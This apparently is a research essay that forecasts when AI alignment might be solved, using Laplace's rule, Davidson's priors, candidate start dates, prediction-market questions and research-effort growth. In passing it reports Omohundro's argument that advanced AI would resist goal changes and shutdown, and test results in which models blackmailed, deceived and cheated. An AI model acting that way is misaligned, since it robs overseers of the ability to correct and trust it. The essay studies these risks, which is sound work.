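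Another commenter answered with Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament, each with about the same chance of working. The critic replied that Edison joined the effort near its end. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing a bulb. Humphry Davy had made short-lived electric lights by the early nineteenth century, and the first patent came some 40 years before Edison's. A constant chance of success might describe Edison's own search, but not the whole history of attempts.

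This seems right as history, and Davidson concedes that the assumption is unrealistic. One of his replies is to move the start date. If the first ten years of alignment research had no chance of success, a forecaster can ignore them and count 16 failures instead of 26. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 for the first year counted, this raises the ten-year forecast only from 7.4% to 8.0%. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chances were much lower in the early years, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of the original model's, provided that both models gave AGI the same probability of arriving in the first century.

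His main reply is that the framework doesn't need the coin tosses. They are one way to arrive at a probability distribution over how much time or effort a problem will take, and a forecaster can adopt the distribution without believing that research works like coin tosses. Cotton-Barratt's fixed-difficulty model, for example, has the sharp threshold the critic describes, so early attempts have no chance of success. But a forecaster who doesn't know the difficulty could still spread probability over it exactly as Davidson's formula does.

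Davidson thinks the shape of the distribution matters much less than the inputs. He compared his standard forecast for AGI with two alternatives that had the same first-trial probability, one with a fixed yearly chance and one that spread probability evenly over the years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the three forecasts were 4.2%, 5.2% and 5.3%. With 1/100, they were 8.9%, 15% and 16%, which still differ by less than a factor of two. By comparison, moving the first-trial probability across his favored range changes the AGI forecast by a factor of six and the alignment forecast by a factor of nearly eight.

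He admits that the argument would fail for a distribution in which the coming years were unusually promising or unpromising, but he thinks nobody in 1956 could reasonably have singled out a particular stretch of the next century in this way. This supports the framework as a starting point, but does little to answer someone in 2026 who has looked at the research and thinks a threshold is close.

The same critic on Epoch AI's post also doubted that a "first trial" exists, since no particular year was clearly the first attempt at AGI, and even if one had been, its chance of success would tell us little about later ones. In practice, a forecaster can set N from a longer period by estimating how likely alignment was to be solved within its first 50 or 100 years, then working backwards to the first-trial probability. This avoids having to judge the first year directly, but the probability for the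 longer period is no less a matter of judgment.

### What the framework leaves out

Davidson lists the omission of evidence about research progress as a weakness, and says that for some people this is the most important evidence they have. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems at the time were still far from AGI. A forecaster who gets 5% should ask whether everything else they know points higher, lower or in no clear direction.

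Such evidence exists for alignment but is hard to interpret. When a model behaves well in tests, current methods may be working, or the tests may just be too easy for it.

Although the framework ignores the content of a problem, Davidson argues that it need not give a respectable probability to everything people have long hoped for, such as the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. These would get different inputs. The first-trial probability should be lower because no serious scientific field is pursuing them, and the search began much earlier. The initial weight on impossibility should also be higher than for general intelligence, which the human brain already shows is possible. Alignment falls somewhere in between, because a serious field is working on it but there is no example of a less capable mind reliably controlling the aims of a much more capable one.

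This reply relies heavily on the inputs, which Davidson acknowledges are crude. If he had made the definition of AGI slightly easier or harder to meet, his judgments about the first-trial probability might not have changed. This problem is probably worse for alignment, because some definitions of "solved" could be far harder to meet than others.

Another academic reviewer objected to the final step, which averages several priors into a single probability. The average can be 8% when all the priors give 8%, or when most give 1% and a few give 40%, and for some decisions the difference matters. Suppose that funding AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not funding it is worth 1 either way. Suppose also that one of five equally plausible priors implies that AGI is near and the other four imply that it is far away. Funding the research then has an average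 value of 3/5, which is less than 1, so a funder who maximizes expected value will not fund it. A funder who minimizes the worst possible regret will fund it, because the regret is 2 for wrongly refusing and only 1 for wrongly funding.

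## Defining a solution to alignment and dating the first attempt

A forecaster who counts 26 years of failure on alignment assumes that the attempt began in 2000 and that people would have recognized a solution if one had appeared. Both assumptions are disputable, and the definition of a solution can matter far more than the start date. Moving the start date from 1960 to 2016 raises the ten-year chance of a solution from 13% to 50% under the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, but only from 2.7% to 3.1% for a forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

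The definition has to come first because a year counts as a failure only if someone could have checked at the end of it and found no solution. Many inventions can be checked by using them, as a light bulb can be by switching it on. *AI Risk Intro 2* quotes a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so no one will be forced to solve it until it is too late. A forecaster therefore can't tell from commercial success whether the problem is solved. Without an agreed check, one forecaster could count 26 failures while another counts 25 and then a success.

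### How the problem changed

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered machines that learn and that act faster than people can follow. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped it. Wiener urged people to improve their understanding of machines as fast as the machines' performance improved, but he offered no method for giving a machine the right purpose.

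Forty-one years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, treated the problem as a design problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people without harming them. The term covered systems far beyond human ability, so he ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also said that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behavior counts as Friendly. Yudkowsky (2004) rewrote the objective in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He later added a note that an unexpected insight had come in two days, after joking in the text that he planned to have one in late June and that the text should stay current until then.

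Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published the following February, that a system with a harmless goal could still do harm. Unless designers took explicit steps to prevent it, almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from being changed. Choosing the right purpose was therefore only part of the problem, because a system with a slightly wrong one might resist correction.

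By 2015 researchers were working on these parts separately. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Nate Soares on value learning, the problem of how a system could learn what to value when its formal instructions may fit human intentions poorly. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues studied how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. None of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements. The terminology was also changing. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, has a chapter on "the value learning problem", which they renamed "value specification" when they retitled the document.

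Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), mostly from Google and OpenAI, then moved the problem into ordinary machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described the problem as preventing accidents, and gave the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time, or switch off its own vision so that it would find no messes. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and thought that arguing about superintelligence could lead to needless speculation.

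Language models changed the problem again. Prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, according to *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing turned out to understand those values fairly well, and much of the work shifted to overseeing systems that may become smarter than their overseers. One approach uses weaker but trusted models to monitor stronger ones. In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team, Superalignment, four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence.

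All of these people wanted machines to do what humans intend, but they would have disagreed about what counted as a solution. A cleaning robot that never broke a vase would have been real progress on the problem as posed in 2016, but almost none on the problem as posed in 2001.

### Four possible definitions

One possible solution to alignment is a proof that AI systems built in a certain way will pursue what their operators intend. Mathematicians could check the proof, but AI researchers would have to judge whether its assumptions hold for real systems. To count as a solution in 2026, the proof would have to cover large trained neural networks.

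Proofs under narrower assumptions already exist. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that already have some values while they learn others, which can give them a reason to manipulate the learning. He found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, which are numerical scores for outcomes, but acknowledged that this condition may be too restrictive. Research groups also disagree about whole approaches. Researchers at CHAI, Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, hope that AI systems could work out what people want by treating the task as a cooperative game. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains MIRI's objection that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence, and that nobody would know how to do it correctly even if it were possible.

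Another candidate is a method that works for a stated class of system. Developers and independent testers could judge it by applying it to many models. Some people think such a method exists, or nearly does, for models of 2026. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, objects that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expects a lot to break down once models are superhuman.

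Garriga-Alonso and Leike could agree about every existing model and still disagree about whether alignment is solved, so the forecaster has to specify in advance which models a solution must cover. Someone can reach a target such as "models as capable as the best of 2026" on a particular date, but "the best models available" changes with every release.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith focuses on the hardest class of AI systems, full-blown superintelligences, and distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding or handling it. In earlier notes with the same title, he counts the problem as solved only if people can get a significant portion of superintelligence's benefits from superintelligent agents themselves. By that standard, nothing researchers do with 2026 models could count as a solution, and neither could a permanent ban on building stronger ones.

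Alignment could instead count as solved when outsiders accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The outsiders would be regulators, auditors or researchers who have no stake in the result and enough access to test the argument. In 2026, they would have to accept a case for a leading developer's most capable model. Acceptance has a date, so it is easy to count. But it applies to one system in one use, and the next model needs a new case, so a forecaster might require acceptance for several generations of models in a row.

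The last candidate is a measured failure rate. Transformer quotes Russell as saying that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to levels that people accept from other sources, such as nuclear reactors. Anyone with access to a model could check whether it meets such a target by running enough tests. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one task in a million, testers need about three million tasks in a row without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for a run of failed years.

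In 2026 a clean run of that length could count as a solution for ordinary misbehavior, such as lying to a user, but not for a catastrophe, which nobody can safely test for directly. The result would hold only for conditions similar to those in the tests. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot whose strategies for cleaning an office would be dangerous on a factory floor.

A forecast based on the problem's age probably needs to define a solution as a method that keeps a fixed class of AI system within a maximum failure rate, because outsiders could tell when someone had found one. This definition would leave out much of what worries Leike and Carlsmith.

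### How forecasting questions decide

Forecasting sites have had to define what counts as a solution to alignment, because every question needs rules for deciding the answer. Many of their alignment questions leave that decision to a company or a single expert.

The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* resolves based on an announcement by the company. In June 2026, the pooled forecast from 218 members was a 1% chance of such an announcement by June 30, 2027.

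On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, the question *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* relied on a critic's judgment. It would resolve YES if Yudkowsky believed that the team had met its goal, and NO if the team dissolved before he believed that. One trader asked whose "core technical challenges" counted, since Yudkowsky might call a problem technical that OpenAI considered political. The creator chose Yudkowsky's version. The trader replied that the team might then have already failed by working on a different problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the creator resolved the question NO after Yudkowsky shared a post about the news.

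Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* sets a stricter condition, requiring OpenAI to claim with more than 95% confidence that it could build a safe superintelligence with its existing techniques. The market resolves NO if the company's senior leaders disagree. As of September 2025, traders gave OpenAI a 21% chance of making such a claim before 2030. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* gave a 23% chance that the company would admit after 2027 that it had not solved the problem. The periods differ somewhat and both markets were tiny, but together the figures imply at least a 56% chance that OpenAI will say neither. Such forecasts depend on what a company is willing to say as well as on what it can do.

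Asking many experts avoids relying on one company. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment techniques sufficient* (2025) has had a median answer of 30%, then 41% in September 2025, and 20% in June 2026. These are shares of experts, so a forecaster would still have to decide how large a share amounts to a solution. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) instead suggests a "resolution council" of forecasters for questions that have no clear source for an answer. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* is to be resolved mainly on the verdicts of three leading AI systems. A panel can answer a vague question, but nobody can know in advance what standard it will apply.

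Some questions also set a deadline that depends on AI progress. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* (2022) reports a 10% forecast that someone would solve the "control problem" before the first AGI. That target is broader than alignment, because it also covers ways of restricting what an AI can do. But the question resolves NO if the solution comes after AGI, even if superintelligence doesn't exist yet. By December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* showed a 1% chance of a solution before "weak" AGI. A low forecast on these questions could mean that alignment is hard or that AGI is close.

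### What a moving target does to the count

If a forecaster restarts the count whenever researchers restate the problem, and the restatements are never more than ten years apart, the count never exceeds ten years. The time-invariant rule then always gives at least a 50% chance of a solution in the next ten years. Someone who restarted the count in 2001, 2008 and 2016 would have given at least that chance in every year from 2001 to 2026.

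Never restarting the clock can be just as wrong, because it treats failures on an old problem as evidence about a new one. The decision to restart should depend on how informative the old failures are about the new problem. A change of name, such as from "value learning" to "value specification", is no reason to discard them.

Partial successes can also go uncounted. Once someone solves a part of alignment, people tend to use the term only for the parts that remain, so the history looks like an unbroken run of failures. If one of the 26 years had produced a success that a forecaster should have counted, the chance of a success in 2027 under Laplace's rule would rise from 1 in 28 to 2 in 28, and the chance of at least one within ten years would rise from 27% to 47%.

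The higher figures would be forecasts of another partial success, not a complete solution. A forecaster can reasonably choose either target but has to apply the same one to the past and the future. If "alignment" always means whatever nobody has solved yet, the problem will stay open by definition, and its age will not be evidence of its difficulty.

Some problems disappear without anyone solving them. In 2015 MIRI asked how a system could learn human values from labeled examples. Developers later got models with a fairly good grasp of those values, largely as a by-product of training on human text. Counting this as a success would give alignment research too much credit, but counting each further year as a failure would assume that the original question still matters as much as it did in 2015.

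The standard way to handle such cases in survival analysis is called censoring. When researchers in a medical study lose touch with a patient, they count the time they know the patient survived, and record neither a death nor a recovery after that. Similarly, a forecaster can count the years until a problem stopped mattering as failures and then stop counting. But only part of the old problem has gone. A model can understand what people value without acting on it, and Transformer notes that tests designed to provoke misbehavior have produced blackmail, deception and cheating.

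### Candidate start dates

Davidson's test for a start date is that failures before it should be weak evidence about success after it. For AGI he considered 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols; 1945, the date of the first digital computer; 1956; and 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. For alignment, a forecaster can similarly start from the idea, the first organized effort or the arrival of suitable technology.

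The case for 1960 is that Wiener stated the central problem clearly, but he didn't start a continuous research effort. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a much later post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on how closely parts of the article match the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Apparently, people had arrived at similar concerns without building on his work. 1960 does badly on Davidson's test because forty years in which hardly anyone tried to solve the problem are weak evidence of what happens when people do try.

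The Singularity Institute began working on the problem in 2000, and within a year Yudkowsky had written a nearly book-length attempt at a design. Failures after that date came from people who were trying to solve the problem. They are still weak evidence about the present, because the institute was small and its early designs relied on goal systems that programmers would specify in detail. If those designs had no bearing on neural networks, their failure is little evidence about whether anyone can align such networks.

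Omohundro's 2008 paper brought the argument to an academic conference on AGI and applied it to systems of any design, so its relevance doesn't depend on a particular technology. But it mostly explained why there was a problem, which by itself is a weak reason to date the first attempt to 2008.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the risk widely known, and MIRI released six reports on its research agenda around the same time. A start date of 2014 suits someone who thinks the problem needed more attention before a solution had a realistic chance, although it doesn't mark any change in what researchers could test.

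One could date the first attempt to 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) set out problems that researchers could study by experiment on existing systems. Earlier years of argument without experiments may be poor evidence about what experiments can achieve. But the paper also reviews a sizable older literature on some of its five problems, including safe exploration and changes in a system's environment, so work on those problems began earlier.

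The latest candidate for the starting date is 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could follow a wide range of written requests. Most current alignment methods were developed for its successors. Someone who defines a solution as a method for aligning language models has good reason to ignore earlier work.

Leike's point about easy mode suggests dating the first attempt even later. If work on models that aren't superhuman teaches us little about models that are, the first relevant attempt hasn't started, so there are no years of failure to count. The time-invariant rule then gives a 100% chance of success within ten years, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a sensible 3.2%.

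A strict reading of Davidson's test favors a start date of 2016 or 2020 for current methods, and 2000 for the broader problem that the Singularity Institute set out to solve. The main weakness of counting from 2000 is that the early years, when little research was done, get as much weight as the much more active recent ones. A forecaster can correct for this by counting research effort instead of years.

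### Why the date matters to some forecasters and not others

The table gives the chance of a solution in the ten years after 2026 for each start date. The last two columns use one virtual success.

| Start date | Event | Years counted | Time-invariant Laplace rule | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener's article | 66 | 13% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
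| 2000 | Singularity Institute | 26 | 28% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2008 | Omohundro's paper | 18 | 36% | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book | 12 | 45% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 10 | 50% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 6 | 63% | 8.7% | 3.2% |

In the formula t/(M + T + t), T is the time already spent and M is the median wait expected at the start. Changing the start date changes only T. Under the time-invariant rule, M is zero, so moving the start from 1960 to 2016 cuts the denominator from 76 to 20. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, M is 299, and the same move cuts the denominator only from 375 to 319.

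Someone who already expected to wait centuries therefore loses little by ignoring 56 years of failure.

Davidson found the same pattern for AGI. These are his estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020:

| Start date | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
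| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Under Laplace's rule, Davidson's estimate was 7% with a start in 1800 and 43% with a start in 2000. But with a first-trial probability of 1/1000, starting in 1945, 1956 or 2000 makes no visible difference. Only a start centuries earlier changes such a forecast much, and Davidson considers the 5000 BC row misleading because it treats an ancient year as equal to a modern one.

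Forecasters who can't settle on a date for the first attempt can average over several. Davidson's central estimate for AGI gave 85% of the weight to 1956 and 15% to 2000. For alignment, any average over the six dates in the first table gives a probability between 2.7% and 3.2% if the first-trial probability is 1/300 for every date.

However, the first-trial probability may need to change with the start date. Someone who chooses 2020 because capable language models made the problem workable should also think that the first year after 2020 was more likely to produce a solution than the first year after 1960. With a first-trial probability of 1/50 and a 2020 start, the ten-year chance is 15%, about six times the chance with 1/300 and a 1960 start. Most of that difference comes from the first-trial probability, since 1/300 with a 2020 start gives only 3.2%.

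The definition of a solution has a similar effect, because an easier target deserves a higher first-trial probability. Suppose a forecaster assigns a first-trial probability of 1/20 to finding a method that aligns models as capable as those of 2026, and 1/1000 to finding a complete theory of how to align superintelligence. If both counts start in 2000, the chance of success within the next ten years is 18% for the method and 1% for the theory.

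## Counting research effort instead of years

In the early 2000s, at most a handful of people worked full-time on alignment. By 2025, about 600 people were doing technical work on AI safety. A forecaster who counts calendar years treats each of those years as an equal failure. For a forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting effort instead raises the ten-year chance of a solution from 3% to about 12%. The Lindy rule gives either 28% or more than 90%, depending on the unit of effort.

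Suppose five researchers work on a problem in one year and a thousand in another. If each has the same small chance of finding the answer, the second year is about 200 times as likely to produce it, and a failure in that year is much stronger evidence that the problem is hard. When a field is growing, counting effort therefore gives more weight to recent failures, which lowers the forecast chance of a solution, but it also counts more attempts in the coming decade, which raises it.

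The formula t/(M + T + t) captures both effects if its variables measure effort instead of years. T is then the effort so far, t is the effort in the forecast period, and M is the median total effort expected at the start.

### Three units of attempt

Suppose that the number of alignment researchers grows by 25% a year from 2000 to 2036, so that total effort grows at about the same rate. Three possible trials then give very different forecasts:

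| Trial | Trials in the next ten years, as a multiple of all trials so far | Lindy rule | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 0.38 | 28% | 3.0% |
| One researcher-year | 8.3 | 89% | 0.2% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 0.38 | 28% | 11% |

At 25% annual growth, total effort multiplies by 9.3 in ten years, so the coming decade will contain 8.3 times as much work as all previous years combined. The Lindy rule sets M to zero, which gives an 8.3/9.3, or 89%, chance of a solution in that decade. The same calculation in 2016 would have given a 90% chance of a solution by the end of 2026. If alignment is still unsolved in 2036, the calculation will give 89% again. Davidson rejects plain researcher-years for AGI partly because, if effort kept growing, even a thousand years of failure would leave the forecaster just as confident of success in the next year.

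The 0.2% in the same row comes from a very large M. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a median wait of 299 years in a typical field. If that field grew by 4.3% a year, its workforce would be almost 300,000 times larger by the end, and nearly all of the work would fall in the last century. Ten more years of alignment research would be tiny compared with that total. Counting plain researcher-years can therefore give a probability near 0 or near 1, depending on M. It also concentrates the probability around one date, which doesn't suit a forecaster who is deeply unsure how hard the problem is.

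Counting 1% rises avoids this. At 25% annual growth, each year contains 22.4 such rises (ln(1.25)/ln(1.01)), which gives 583 since 2000 and 224 in the next ten years. These counts have the same ratio as 26 and ten calendar years, so the Lindy forecast stays at 28%.

### Where the 1% comes from

Davidson derives this trial from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technological progress:

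dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

A is the level of technology, which for alignment would be how much is known about aligning AI systems. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new work. It is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive and negative if the remaining ideas get harder to find.

To get from researchers to total effort, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate from the beginning of the field, when A was close to zero. The integral of L is R, the total researcher-years so far, so

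A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) = δR

and therefore

A = k · R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ) and k a positive constant

A 1% rise in R multiplies A by 1.01^m, whether R is ten researcher-years or ten thousand. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, so each 1% rise in R increases A by 2.01%.

The derivation requires φ to be less than 1. If φ were exactly 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing workforce would raise that rate. Jones ruled this out because twentieth-century data show research workforces growing exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant.

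To convert progress into a chance of success, Davidson also assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing the solution. His reasons are that each further 1% seems to bring a similar amount of qualitative progress, and that his uncertainty about the effort required spans several orders of magnitude. If equal absolute increases in A had the same chance instead, major breakthroughs would become more frequent with each 1% of progress, and he sees no sign of that.

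For alignment this assumption is harder to check, because nobody has an agreed measure of A.

### Converting a yearly probability

A first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year has to be converted before it can apply to each 1% rise in research effort, because a year may contain many such rises. Davidson chooses the new probability so that both definitions of a trial give the same forecast for a field whose research effort grows at a typical rate. For that rate he mainly uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014.

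At that rate a year contains 4.2 rises, and the 299-year median becomes about 1,265 of them. AI research grew faster. Davidson's preferred evidence was an 11.4% annual increase in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years, which he rounded to 11%. Each year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 become 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40:

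40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

With calendar years, the forecast for AGI was 4.2%. Other sources suggested growth of 3% to 21%, which gives forecasts of 3.2% to 11%.

For alignment, 25% growth makes each year count as 5.3 typical years, so the forecast is 53/(299 + 138 + 53), or 11%. Faster growth raises this forecast toward the Lindy figure of 28% because it increases both past failures and future attempts relative to M, which stays at 299 typical years. The Lindy forecast doesn't rise because its M is zero and growth multiplies past failures and future attempts equally.

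### How large the field is

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) provides evidence on the early field. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* and the staff lists of safety organizations provide later headcounts. Recent funding figures appear in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

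| Year | Estimate | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, almost all by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending by more than 50 organizations, including companies, with explicit AI safety programs | AI Impacts |
| End of 2016 | 10 to 14 people | Technical researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain only | AI Impacts |
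| About 2022 | 267 people (90% range 110 to 552) | Full-time equivalents in technical AI safety | *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* |
| 2025 | About 600 people | Full-time equivalents at about 70 technical AI safety organizations and teams | Staff lists |
| 2024, 2025, 2026 | $168 million, $351 million, over $1 billion | One funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding; 2026 is a projection | Coefficient Giving |
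| 2025, 2026 | About $570 million, $1.85 billion | Total for 13 funders of AI safety of all kinds, with some money counted twice; 2026 is a projection | Manifund |

A curve fitted to staff numbers from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the underlying data use each organization's 2025 staff count for every year since it opened. If the field had grown at 21% a year to reach 600 people in 2025, it would have had 108 in 2016. The $6.6 million spent that year would have been only $61,000 per person, while AI Impacts put the cost of a company researcher at about $300,000.

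Growth from 267 people to 600 in three years is 31% a year. This rate may be too high if the later count found more organizations. But 30% annual growth fits the older evidence better. It implies 57 people in 2016, at about $115,000 each, and roughly one person in 2000, when the Singularity Institute opened.

At 30% growth, researchers will have put about 3,400 researcher-years into the problem by the end of 2026. More than half of that work dates from 2024 or later, and the first 13 of the 26 years account for only 3% of it. The forecast for the next ten years becomes:

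| Growth in effort | Researcher-years, Lindy rule | 1% rises, Lindy rule | 1% rises, first-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 85% | 28% | 10% |
| 25% | 89% | 28% | 11% |
| 30% | 93% | 28% | 12% |

These forecasts depend only on how fast research effort grows, so they would not change even if the true number of researchers were three times higher in every year.

Funding would give a much higher growth rate, about 70% a year. It rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to more than $1 billion in 2026, even though the later figure covers only one funder. But much of the increase reflects higher costs. AI Impacts notes that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could cost ten times as much without doing ten times as much research. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. Some of its commitments also cover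 two or three years of work. Donations can jump for unrelated reasons too, as in 2017, when people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency gave money to MIRI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. And most of these totals cover more than alignment. An exception is the £27 million Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and is run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

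### What could change the 12%

The growth rate of a typical field may be the weakest input. The 4.3% figure describes the whole American research workforce, which was already large in 1930. A new field that starts with one person can grow much faster for decades, and research on the problems used to set the first-trial probability at 1/300 may also have grown quickly at first. When Davidson tried 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, his AGI forecast fell from 8% to 5.1%. The same change lowers the alignment forecast from 12% to 7.7%. If effort on comparable problems also grew 30% a year, the alignment forecast would return to 3%.

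The 12% forecast also depends on the field continuing to grow 30% a year, which would bring it to nearly 11,000 people by 2036. That seems possible, but if the workforce stayed at its 2026 size, total effort would only slightly more than triple in ten years. The forecast would then be 5.8%, or 15% under the Lindy rule.

A smaller problem is that the forecaster has to choose an initial amount of effort, because effort can't rise by 1% from zero. The steady-growth calculation assumes almost four researcher-years of work before 2000. Starting from a single researcher-year instead adds about 130 past failures and lowers the forecast from 12% to 11%.

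The number of virtual successes affects the forecast more than it did with calendar years, because the failures now have more influence. Using half a virtual success lowers the alignment forecast from 12% to 9%, whereas it lowers the forecast from 3.0% to 2.7% when each trial is a calendar year.

### Does a researcher-year measure progress?

Researchers often duplicate each other's work. Fuller versions of Jones's equation allow for this by replacing L with L^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is a half, quadrupling the workforce only doubles its useful output. This roughly halves the number of 1% rises in useful effort each year, both in alignment and in the typical field used in the conversion, so neither their ratio nor the 12% changes. Duplication lowers the forecast only if it is worse in alignment than elsewhere, which is possible in a small field where many people read the same few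 research agendas.

Diminishing returns cancel out in a similar way. A forecaster who measures research effort in 1% increases already assumes that the thousandth researcher-year adds less than the tenth. Any value of φ below 1 gives the same result, as long as alignment resembles other fields.

Quality is harder to account for. Many of the newest researchers came through short fellowships and need supervision from experienced people, who are scarce. If the average researcher's contribution fell by 5% a year while the workforce grew by 30%, useful effort would grow by about 24% and the forecast would be 10.5%. If the average were low but constant, the forecast would not change.

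A more serious objection is that much of the counted effort goes to problems other than alignment. The staff lists include people who study how to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards, or who test models for dangerous abilities. Of the about 2,300 AI safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, only about a quarter were mainly about alignment training or overseeing systems that people can't easily check. The forecast depends on the growth rate of relevant effort, which could be higher or lower than that of the whole field.

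The staff lists also leave people out. Of the safety papers from 2026, only about one in six had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organization or funder. The number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, more than doubling each year on average. Some of that increase came from safety researchers starting to publish at conferences and other researchers starting to describe their work as safety. Even so, research on the subject has probably grown faster than the dedicated organizations have.

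Capability research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, may also contribute to alignment, since ordinary training on human text gave models much of their understanding of human values. AI Impacts excluded mainstream computer science from its count, even where it might prove relevant. Counting all AI research as work on alignment would lower the forecast, because AI research as a whole is much larger and, on Davidson's figure, grew by only about 11% a year, so the next decade adds fewer 1% rises. With a start in 2000, the forecast is 6.6%. It seems more reasonable to count a small share of capability research, but nobody has a good way to measure that share.

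Another weakness Davidson mentions is that none of these trials counts a growing workforce as evidence of progress, even though people often join a field because earlier work went well. That is probably less true of alignment. Coefficient Giving attributes its faster spending partly to rapid progress in AI capabilities and partly to wanting organizations to be ready for an expected increase in donations, neither of which is evidence that a solution is closer.

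### Work done by AI systems

Better tools don't normally need to be counted separately. Researchers in typical fields also got computers and better instruments, so the conversion from calendar years already allows for ordinary improvements. AI systems that do research themselves are different because they can increase the amount of work without adding people. Coefficient Giving cites the rise of agentic coding, in which AI systems write and run software with little supervision, among its reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. Much of the experimental work in alignment consists of writing and running software.

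One way to include this work is to ask how many researcher-years people would have needed to get the same results. An AI system that ran a set of experiments in a day would get credit for six months if a person would have taken six months. The next table starts from 3,400 researcher-years at the end of 2026 and shows how much difference AI labor could make over ten years:

| Increase in total effort by the end of 2036 | Number of 1% rises | Lindy rule | First-trial probability 1/300 |
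|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold (people only, growing at 30%) | 264 | 28% | 12% |
| 100-fold | 463 | 40% | 19% |
| 1,000-fold | 694 | 50% | 26% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,389 | 67% | 42% |

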